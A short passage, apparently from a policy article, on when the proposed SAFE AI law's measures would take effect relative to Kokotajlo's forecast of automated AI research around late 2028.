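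Most of SAFE AI's measures would start eighteen months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, when Kokotajlo thinks companies may already have automated AI research. Until then, the United States would depend largely on the executive reviews it already has.
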